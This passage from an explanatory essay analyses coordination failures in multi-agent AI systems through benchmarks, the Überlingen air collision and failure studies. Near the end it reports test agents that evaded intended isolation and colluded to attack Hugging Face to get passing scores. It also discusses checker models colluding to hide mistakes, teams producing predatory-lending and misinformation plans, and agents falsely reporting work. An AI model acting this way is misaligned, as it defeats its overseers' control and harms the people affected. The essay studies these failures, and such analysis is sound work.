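| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

These percentages are changes in the number of completed tasks, so a large increase can still mean a modest result. The bonus almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but the simple program completed twice as many. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output with limited visibility but still completed only 25 tasks.

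Yadav and colleagues also use the remedies to diagnose why a model fails. They reason that an explicit policy should help models limited by competence, which can't work out what to do, and that a bonus should help models limited by cooperation, which choose not to share. This method is unreliable because a model can respond to both remedies, as GPT-5-mini did strongly. They first called it limited by cooperation, based on the automation test, but later listed it among the models limited by competence because the policy doubled its output.

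Both changes could also work on either kind of agent. The policy instructs agents to send information to anyone who requests it, which gives a reluctant agent a direct order and a confused agent guidance. The bonus gave selfish agents a reason to share and drew every agent's attention to sending. If agents counted the bonus as part of the system's revenue, it gave group-minded agents another reason to share. The results are therefore better evidence that these changes help than they are of why the agents failed.

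The result is still useful to developers because three sentences of instructions made the group more productive with every one of these models, while a general appeal to cooperate was not enough for most of them. The gains for the two best models were small. Hiding information was riskier because Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer tasks without it, though its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

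### Two programmers who can't see each other's work

Programmers who share a code base rarely have one obvious plan. Two new features may require changes to the same lines, and there may be several good ways to fit them together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task combines two small features, averaging about 52 changed lines each.

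Two copies of a model each receive the description of a different feature and work on separate copies of the program. They can message each other at any time, but they can't see each other's code or instructions. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged version passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent receives both descriptions and builds both features. The table gives success rates calculated from the published counts.

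| Model | One agent | Pair | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

*CooperBench* reports in its abstract that performance drops by an average of 30% when agents work in pairs instead of alone, while Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best agents lose nearly half their capability. The larger figure refers to the three strongest models, which together solved 858 tasks alone and 442 in pairs, a drop of 48%. Across all five models, the drop is 46% in the number of tasks solved and 41% by a measure that accounts for difficulty. No obvious way of averaging the published counts gives 30%, but the counts are consistent with the "at least 30%" in the later conference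 version by Khatua and colleagues. It's safest to say that pairs solved between 40% and 50% fewer tasks than single agents.

The single agent has an advantage because, like the single controller in team theory, it knows both features and can see all the code. Part of the drop may therefore be due to missing information. To check this, Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of human developers under the same rules. The human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks and the agents solved three out of ten, so the rules don't make success impossible. But the developers may have been better programmers than the models, which solved fewer than half the tasks even working alone.

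Stronger evidence comes from tasks on which each agent could implement its own feature when working separately. Even on these, the best models failed as pairs about half the time. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent that succeeds once can fail the next time, but a lack of coding skill is unlikely to explain all of them.

The agents were also scored together, but they didn't quite have a shared goal. Each agent had instructions to implement its own feature and prevent merge conflicts, but not to make sure that its partner's feature worked. An agent could therefore follow its instructions fully and still break its partner's feature, as long as it didn't cause a conflict. Khatua and colleagues attribute the drop to poor coordination, and most of their examples fit this explanation, but they didn't test whether a prompt describing the joint goal would reduce the drop.

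### Why talking didn't help

When Khatua and colleagues removed the agents' ability to send messages, the success rate hardly changed. Averaged over the five models, pairs that could send messages had a success rate half a percentage point lower than pairs that couldn't. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the average success rate.

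In one case, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first was adding an option to treat capital and small letters as different, which was supposed to be off by default. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options, but it reported the first agent's option as on by default, and neither agent noticed the error.

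The agents had agreed on where to make changes but not on what the changes should do, like the two drivers who are linked by radio but never discuss which side of the road to drive on.

Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. These are correlations, and some of the difference may arise because easier tasks are easier to plan. However, early planning was linked to fewer conflicts at almost every level of difficulty.

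The researchers read through 50 failed attempts and assigned a cause to each:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and its partner carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent failed to do something it had promised, or made a promise that its partner couldn't check.
- In 26%, an agent left a question unanswered or failed to pass on something important.

Nothing in these tasks rewarded breaking a promise, so a broken promise need not mean that the agents had different preferences. In the published examples, an agent reports a change that is missing from its code, and its partner, which can't see the code, builds on the false report. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes this worse, because developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify. That distrust is sensible when a stranger may be lying, but it makes it harder to work with a teammate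 whose work the model can't see.

These results do not show how often agents fail in ordinary software projects, because the researchers chose features whose code overlaps. In 77% of the tasks, even the correct solutions to the two features conflict. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which introduces a similar test for pairs of agents, warns that tasks selected this way measure how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts arise.

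### When two agents do better than one

Results for models released in 2026 are less discouraging. A project report from CooperBench (2026) gives results for GPT-5.5 working alone and in two kinds of pair. In the looser kind, the agents were equals who could fetch each other's work through git, a standard system for sharing code. In the other, one agent led, and both used a shared task list and scratchpad.

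| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equals sharing code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Leader and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Two equal agents still did worse than one agent, but the gap was much smaller than with GPT-5. We can't attribute all of this improvement to the newer model, because the GPT-5 pairs couldn't fetch each other's work.

Sharing code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of tasks, the two equal agents submitted identical work. Each had fetched the other's changes, and both had settled on a solution to one feature and lost the other feature. Like the campers looking for firewood, they did the same job when they needed to split the work.

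The leader's main contribution was combining the two sets of changes. The member finished its feature after about two minutes and stopped. The leader then spent another two minutes fitting the member's work into its own and running the tests again. This arrangement closed the information gap by making the leader something like the single controller, able to see everything it needed. It also made success depend on the leader. In 87% of these teams' failures, the combined program was too broken for any test to run.

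The task list and scratchpad also helped. In a smaller trial, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Formal rules for working together made no clear difference, since the team passed 35 of 50 without them.

*Relic* (2026) reports an even larger effect without a permanent leader. On 47 tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 26 alone. Two ordinary copies working as equals passed 13, while two copies organised as the paper proposes passed 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to be meaningful, but reorganising the two copies more than doubled the number of tasks they passed.

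Neither result shows that two agents use resources better than one. In the GPT-5.5 teams, the leader and member together worked for about 6.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.8 for the single agent. With the extra time, a single agent might check its work and match the team's success. Comparing the different kinds of pair is more informative, because the models and tasks were the same. Better organisation raised the group's success without retraining any agent, so much of the loosely organised pairs' shortfall was in collective capability.

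### Facts that only one agent knows

In a hidden profile, group members don't know which of their facts the others lack, whereas the programmers knew that their partner was working on another feature. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests groups of language models with a design adapted from Stasser and Titus's experiment with students. Each group can identify the best option only by pooling its members' facts.

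The experimenters compare each group with a single agent that has all the facts, and they use only problems that such an agent can solve. If a group fails, the cause is therefore how its members exchanged facts, not how well each can reason. Because the members can talk without penalty, they could in principle do as well as the fully informed agent.

*Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems, and says that groups of language models reproduce many of the failures seen in people. It adds that more agents or more rounds of discussion don't guarantee a better decision.

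In the information-sharing experiment, a directory listed every piece and its holder, so an agent always knew what to ask for. In a hidden profile, agents can't ask for a fact they have never heard of, so its holder has to realise that it is worth mentioning. A group whose members fail to share such facts may still reach a confident consensus. Its members may have followed a large initial majority, as the agents did in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, so agreement is a poor sign that a group has used what its members know.

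### Larger teams

Larger teams might be expected to coordinate worse than pairs, because each new agent has to deal with everyone already there. The number of pairs therefore grows faster than the number of agents, reaching 36 in a team of nine. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams of up to nine agents and found that the effort spent on communication grew faster than the team did. Coordination also became much less efficient beyond a moderate team size.

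In a small test by Khatua and colleagues on 46 coding tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall may have occurred because more features had to work, if each additional agent brought its own. If each feature independently had an 83% chance of working, the success rate would match the observed rate for two features, then fall to 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates for three and four agents were well below this, so the larger groups probably also had more trouble coordinating.

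The decline was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on physical tasks. The average success rate across all the models tested fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. Some weak models declined more, and one fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four. Letting the agents communicate generally helped, but less than pooling all their information in one place.

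Yadav and colleagues also repeated their experiment with twice as many agents, 20, for which the best possible output is about 400 tasks. Measured against what the simple program achieved, doubling the group seriously hurt some models and barely affected others. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1 from more than 40% to 20%, while o3-mini slipped only from 50% to 47% and o3 rose slightly from 17% to 18%. The paper reports a dramatic loss of efficiency, with the share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted apparently falling from 95.4% to 46.8%. But the efficiency figures for 20 agents all equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, so they measure total output and aren't comparable with the earlier figures.

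## Coordination failures in working systems

In an experiment, the payoffs or instructions specify what the agents are supposed to want. Outside the laboratory, we have to infer people's preferences from what they said, did and stood to lose. This is easiest when a failure would kill the people making the decisions.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near the German town of Überlingen with a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on the two planes died. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

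Both planes were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each plane also carried TCAS, a warning system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and works without help from the ground. When two planes with TCAS are about 35 seconds from their closest approach and too close in altitude, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

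| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS sounds "climb, climb" | TCAS sounds "descend, descend", and the crew obey |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS sounds "increase descent" |
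| 21:35:19 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS sounds "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the first TCAS order, the copilot pointed out that it was "climb". The captain, referring to the controller, answered, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but he pushed forward again after the controller repeated his order to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other plane was to their right, when it was to their left.

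The controller didn't know that either crew had received an order from TCAS, because nobody had yet activated the link that would have sent such orders to the ground. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and was also guiding a late Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. Planned work on the computer systems had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning. A warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

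Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone the responsible controller in Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to consult him first, and they couldn't reach him.

### Two plans that each worked

The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended. Either plan would have prevented the collision, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

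| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends** | Planes miss by about 1,100 feet | Planes collide |
| **Tupolev climbs** | Planes miss by about 700 feet | Planes miss by a safe distance |

Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS orders would have kept the planes safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The other two distances are rough estimates made for this table. The 1,100 feet is the height the Tupolev had lost by the time of the collision, and the 700 feet is based on the Tupolev climbing at the rate TCAS requires. Even if the Boeing had stayed level, the planes would have passed closer than the rules allowed, because the controller gave his order too late.

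The crews were in much the same position as the two drivers who keep to opposite sides, and Sourbut and colleagues' measures would also give each crew an individual capability of 0. But the BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly, and FlightGlobal's headline, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, reflects this. The investigators compared each crew's actions with the rules and the information the crew had, which seems a fairer test of individual capability.

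In the table, the Tupolev avoids a collision by climbing, whatever the Boeing does. But its crew could have worked this out only if they knew that TCAS would not tell the Boeing to climb too. German guidance for pilots warned that the system might coordinate with another aircraft "unknown to the pilot". The Tupolev's crew had learned about TCAS in lessons and on a parked plane, but had not practiced with it in a simulator. According to their airline, they had never faced a TCAS conflict in flight.

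### Which order comes first

Pilots had no single clear rule about what to do when the controller and TCAS disagreed. BFU found several, some of which contradicted each other:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, told pilots in one document to avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. In another it described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their best judgement.
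- The manufacturer of TCAS described it as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its orders when these conflicted with a controller's clearance.
- The Tupolev's flight manual named looking out of the window and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another part of the same manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order.
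- The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order.

Russia's national rules contained yet another plan. If two planes met at the same height, the pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend, and the pilot who saw the other on the right had to climb. This would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS plan, and it would also have worked if both crews had used it. The Russian rule may have played no part, since the captain gave the controller's order as his reason for descending, but it was one of several workable conventions in use at once.

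FlightGlobal reports that ICAO's rules were ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. According to Code7700, a website run by a pilot, American crews had always put TCAS ahead of the controller, and ICAO now agrees. Putting the controller first would also have prevented this collision if both crews had done it. But putting TCAS first is the better convention, because TCAS gives both crews matching orders at the same moment and still works when a controller is late or distracted.

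Engineers had already developed another remedy before the accident, a change to the TCAS software that made it better at reversing an order when the other plane wasn't moving as expected. The original design worked only if both crews followed its orders. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that the new version would have reversed its orders in time, and that the planes would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

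### Did everyone want the same thing?

The evidence that the two crews and the controller shared preferences is about as strong as it can be outside an experiment. Both crews would die in a collision, and the controller had nothing to gain from one. The recordings also show them all trying to prevent it. In the last two seconds, the Boeing's crew pushed their controls fully forward and the Tupolev's crew pulled theirs back.

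This applies only to the final minutes, though. BFU also listed among the causes that the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, had for years tolerated one of the two night controllers resting when traffic was light. FlightGlobal reports that Skyguide later accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management. Controllers who wanted rest, and managers who let them have it, may have weighed a small risk of collision differently from the passengers. This difference in preferences may have helped to leave one man in charge of two workstations, even though everyone agreed about what should happen next.

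We also can't tell from the collision how often such contradictions lead to disaster, since investigators studied this encounter because the planes collided. We would need records of other crews who received conflicting orders, including those who chose the same plan and landed safely. We should also treat some of the details with caution, since a later reanalysis, *Final Report*, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of the German report.

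### Sorting the failures of AI agents

To find out which failures are common, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records of 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing roles such as chief executive and programmer.

The frameworks were real products that developers could use, but the runs were tests on standard problem sets. More than a third of the runs were of a single framework answering mathematics or exam questions. The models are also old by now; the most recent is from early 2025.

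Six experts read about 150 of the records and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it was measured on only 15 records, among people who had just spent hours settling what the labels meant.

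OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had identified, and about 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. These errors matter little for common kinds of failure but could greatly distort the figures for rare ones.

Cemri and colleagues put six of the 14 kinds in a category they call "inter-agent misalignment".

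| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent acts on a wrong assumption when it should have asked | 6.8% |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores what another has told it | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds important information | 0.85% |

These add up to about 32%. Another 44% are system design failures, such as repeating steps or not recognising that a task is finished. About 24% are failures in checking the result.

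The 32% is a poor estimate of how much goes wrong between agents. The most common failure in the category, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can happen to an agent working alone. The total falls to 19% without it, and to less than 10% if we count only failures to ask, tell or listen. But the category also leaves out some coordination failures. In ChatDev, for example, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. The researchers classed this as disobeying a role, which comes under system design.

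### What "misalignment" means here

Cemri and colleagues define the category as a breakdown in the flow of information between agents during a task. Despite the category's name, none of its six failures requires the agents to have different goals. In one example, two agents were working on the same request from the same user. The agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent, which didn't ask and kept trying to log in with the wrong username.

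The label has misled other writers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists "conflicting objectives" among the failures in this category, although none of its six kinds of failure involves objectives. *ToMAS* (2026) stays closer to the original, describing agents that don't correctly track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions.

Agents that share a task don't necessarily share preferences. A framework may instruct one agent to write code quickly and another to find faults in it, and each may then put its own role ahead of the finished program. We can't tell from the records whether the agents' preferences differed because, as Cemri and colleagues point out, similar behaviour can have different causes. For instance, an agent that appears to withhold a fact may have lost track of it, or its partner may have ignored the message.

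The researchers learned more about the causes of failure by changing the system and rerunning it. When they gave ChatDev's chief executive agent the final say, with the same model and the same user requests, the system's success rate rose by 9.4%. Adding a step that checked the program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. The first improvement is good evidence of a shortfall in collective capability, because the change altered only who could end a discussion. The second is less clear, since a single agent would probably also benefit from checking its work.

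Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because even skilled people fail in a badly designed organisation. Their two changes show that design matters, but many tasks still failed afterwards. The changes don't show how a stronger model would have performed in the same organisation.

The percentages also don't show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided, since agents working alone also repeat steps and misread instructions. *ToMAS* cites comparisons in which simpler systems generally did better than teams given the same budget, and treats poor coordination as the likely reason. That is plausible, but a team also uses part of its budget for messages, so it would have less left for the task even if its members coordinated perfectly.

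### Three agents and one vague instruction

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes coordination problems in a product feature that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search at the same time and report back.

In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". After one such instruction, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Other early systems created 50 subagents for a simple question or had agents that distracted each other with constant updates.

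The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other once they had started work, so they had no way to divide up the topic. Anthropic's engineers solved this by teaching the lead agent to give each subagent a specific objective, a format for its answer, advice on sources and a clear boundary to its task. They also told it to use one agent for a simple fact, perhaps two to four for a comparison, and possibly more than ten for complex research.

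These subagents probably come as close to having identical preferences as any agents in a working product, because one company built them all and one lead agent gave them their tasks. But each subagent may have done exactly what it was told, in which case the mistake was the lead agent's. We could call this a lack of individual capability in the lead agent or of collective capability in the team. Either way, the subagents needed different instructions, and only the lead agent could provide them.

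On Anthropic's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This doesn't mean that the team coordinated well, because Anthropic's teams typically use almost four times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) as its single agents. In a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A team can therefore duplicate many searches and still beat a single agent.

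Anthropic's account is useful because its engineers could watch the agents work and then change their instructions. However, it is a company's description of its own product. The company doesn't report how often subagents duplicated each other's work before or after the change, and engineers are more likely to write about problems they have solved. Anthropic does acknowledge that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. It considered most programming work less suitable for teams of agents than research, partly because fewer parts of it can be done independently.

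### Agents from different organisations

Anthropic could fix its system by rewriting the lead agent's instructions. This becomes harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers according to who can set the rules:

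- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. An insurer's internal system for processing claims is an example.
- Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on common rules.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure such as the internet, with no central authority.

Reid and colleagues expect new failures at the second tier because the organisations' incentives may conflict. It is more reasonable to assume a common goal at the first tier, where all the agents work for the same principal. This makes an internal system a better place to look for pure miscoordination than a marketplace, where a supplier's agent and a customer's agent may disagree about the price as well as misunderstand each other.

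But organisational boundaries can also cause failures between parties whose interests agree. The planes that collided over Überlingen belonged to operators in Russia and Bahrain, and a Swiss company was controlling them over Germany. None of these organisations could decide for the others whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS. ICAO could, but it had left the matter unclear. Better incentives for the pilots would not have helped, because their own lives already depended on avoiding a collision.

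Software agents could have the same problem if two companies gave them different rules about whose instructions take priority. The framework's main recommendation, that an organisation should work out which risks it can control alone and which depend on rules it shares with others, applies here too. Reid and colleagues base their analysis on existing research and selected examples, so it doesn't establish whether conflicting incentives or incompatible rules cause more failures between organisations.

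## Do the two failures need separate treatment in safety work?

The main argument for treating low collective alignment and low collective capability separately is that they have different causes, so a remedy for one often does nothing for the other. The crews over Überlingen already had every reason to avoid a collision, so stronger incentives would not have saved them. A clearer rule would not make the players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, because each would gain by breaking it.

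Raising the prize in the ten-option matching game from 1 to 1,000 doesn't help the players coordinate. If nothing distinguishes the options, they still match only one time in ten. Likewise, a perfect communication channel would not help the players in the prisoner's dilemma, because each could promise to cooperate and still gain by breaking the promise.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Hammond and colleagues propose different research for the two problems. For agents with the same goal, they suggest communication protocols, conventions and better ways of predicting what other agents will do. For agents with different goals, they suggest payments between agents, credible commitments, principles for choosing between agreements, and training that makes agents more cooperative.

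| Source of the failure | Remedy | Example | Where the remedy doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members gain by acting against the group | Payments, fines or enforceable contracts | A $3 fine makes cooperating the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma | Two callers who both want to talk don't need a larger reward |
| Members prefer different agreements | Bargaining, or a rule for sharing the gains | Two cars take turns on the motorway | Members who want the same outcome have nothing to bargain over |
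| Agents have unsuitable objectives | Different instructions or training | Trained agents cooperate more if they dislike unequal rewards | Two complete altruists can still both choose Low in Hi-Lo |
| Several plans would work | A convention or a leader | Pilots put TCAS ahead of the controller | A member who gains by breaking the rule may break it |
| Members have different information | Shared records, checklists or protocols | Nina tells Omar that the weather is fine | A member with other aims may lie or say nothing |

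Remedies for conflicting preferences are often harder to apply. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods in which agents learn to reward or influence each other had worked only with fairly simple trained agents, not yet with language models. They also doubted that changing agents' objectives would help when rival companies build the agents, since each company wants its agent to serve the company's interests.

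Some remedies can help with both failures. Suppose two companies would both rather share a resource than fight over it, but each follows a principle of fairness that gives it 60%. Their preferences conflict, and they also lack a common rule for choosing between acceptable divisions. Hammond and colleagues note that conflict can arise in this way, and that private information can contribute to both conflict and miscoordination. A group may therefore benefit from a shared rule or better information even before anyone has worked out which failure it has.

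### When better coordination does harm

Raising collective capability helps a principal only if the group pursues something the principal wants. Suppose two sellers' pricing programs each choose one of ten high prices, and both profit at their customers' expense only when the prices match. If the programs choose at random, customers lose out 10% of the time. This rises to 55% if the programs share a signal in half the rounds, and to 100% if they share one in every round. The programs' preferences are identical throughout, so the customers' losses grow only because the programs get better at coordinating.

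The same problem affects methods for supervising AI. Hammond and colleagues point out that several of these methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. For example, having one model check another's work is worthless if the two can agree to hide mistakes. Better communication between them could therefore make the system less safe.

Unwanted cooperation can involve hundreds of agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in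 about five days.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they shared the goal of getting a passing score anyway. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks.

These agents had enough common interest to work together, and they did so effectively. What they pursued conflicted with what OpenAI wanted, so their individual alignment was low. Better conventions would only have made them more dangerous. Isolation can limit the damage by reducing what a group can do together, but these agents found each other even though OpenAI had intended to isolate them.

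METR's findings don't show how a typical agent would behave, because the 1,200 agents were the ones that joined the discussion, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even so, the incident makes it unsafe to assume that a group can't coordinate just because nobody designed it to.

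### Teams that did better business and behaved worse

A group can also cause harm even when each member behaves well alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single language models with teams of copies of the same model. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the agents in each team different roles and a common goal.

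The researchers used 12 tasks in which making more money, or attracting more readers, conflicted with behaving well. In ten, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The other two were programming tasks. In one, the agents built a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation. In the other, they built a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the system could save money by missing cases.

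For the programming tasks, the researchers directly measured results such as the share of recommended articles that contained misinformation or the share of sepsis cases missed. For the proposals, a language model scored each one separately for business value and ethics. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. It therefore tested whether a model's trained behaviour persisted in a team, not whether it was ethical in a broader sense.

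Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted to make more profit from loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

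Refusals explain part of the difference, because an agent that refuses to write a harmful proposal gets a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the total ethics gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. The teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters were not experts in ethics, but their scores make it unlikely that the gap was just a quirk of the grading model.

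The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

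With Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent, the gap between working alone and working in a team almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap was as large as before. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini did worse on business because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

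The results show that tests of a single agent can't guarantee how a team of its copies will behave. Teams may not always behave worse, since the researchers chose tasks in which the two goals conflict, and they acknowledge that other kinds of team might follow a developer's principles better than a single agent does.

### Why the teams behaved worse

Shen and colleagues read the teams' records to see what had gone wrong. When managers split the work into smaller tasks, the ethical limits often got lost. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, but those with a narrow one, such as financial projections, did their part without considering the whole. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then left those colleagues out of later messages.

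Reviews didn't reliably catch these problems. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

It is hard to say which kind of failure this was. If the agents with narrow tasks didn't know about the ethical limits, the team lacked collective capability, because it failed to pass on important information, as Stasser and Titus's students did. But agents who read a warning and ignored it may have cared more about their own task than about the limits, which would mean their preferences differed from those of the agents who objected. The teams were more effective at producing business results, but less effective if the goal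 was a profitable proposal that also respected the limits.

Writing the limits into every agent's instructions would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap closed, missing information was probably the main cause. If it remained, the agents probably gave the limits less weight when they worked in a team.

Some of the gap may also have come from the teams' wider search for solutions. In the sepsis task, teams tried more varied approaches than single agents did. They produced the solutions with the lowest ethics scores, but also some with high ethics scores and moderate business scores. A principal who could recognise the second kind might prefer a team, despite its lower average.

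Shen and colleagues tested 90 different consultancies and found that size, roles and lines of communication had only small effects on ethics and business scores. When a larger share of the agents had instructions that didn't encourage them to ignore ethics, ethics scores were higher and business scores were lower. In this experiment, changing what the agents were told to pursue improved ethics scores more than reorganising them did, but the results don't show how a structure designed to preserve ethical limits would perform.

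### Conventions that no single agent would predict

Agents that succeed in coordinating can still reach a surprising convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups of identical language-model agents that met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of two words, such as "straight" and "gay", and gained 100 points if its word matched its partner's or lost 50 if it didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings.

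Either word would work as a convention, and the groups almost always settled on one, but the agents' initial preferences did not always predict which. Some groups strengthened an existing preference, some developed one that no individual had shown, and some settled on the word that individuals had been less likely to choose.

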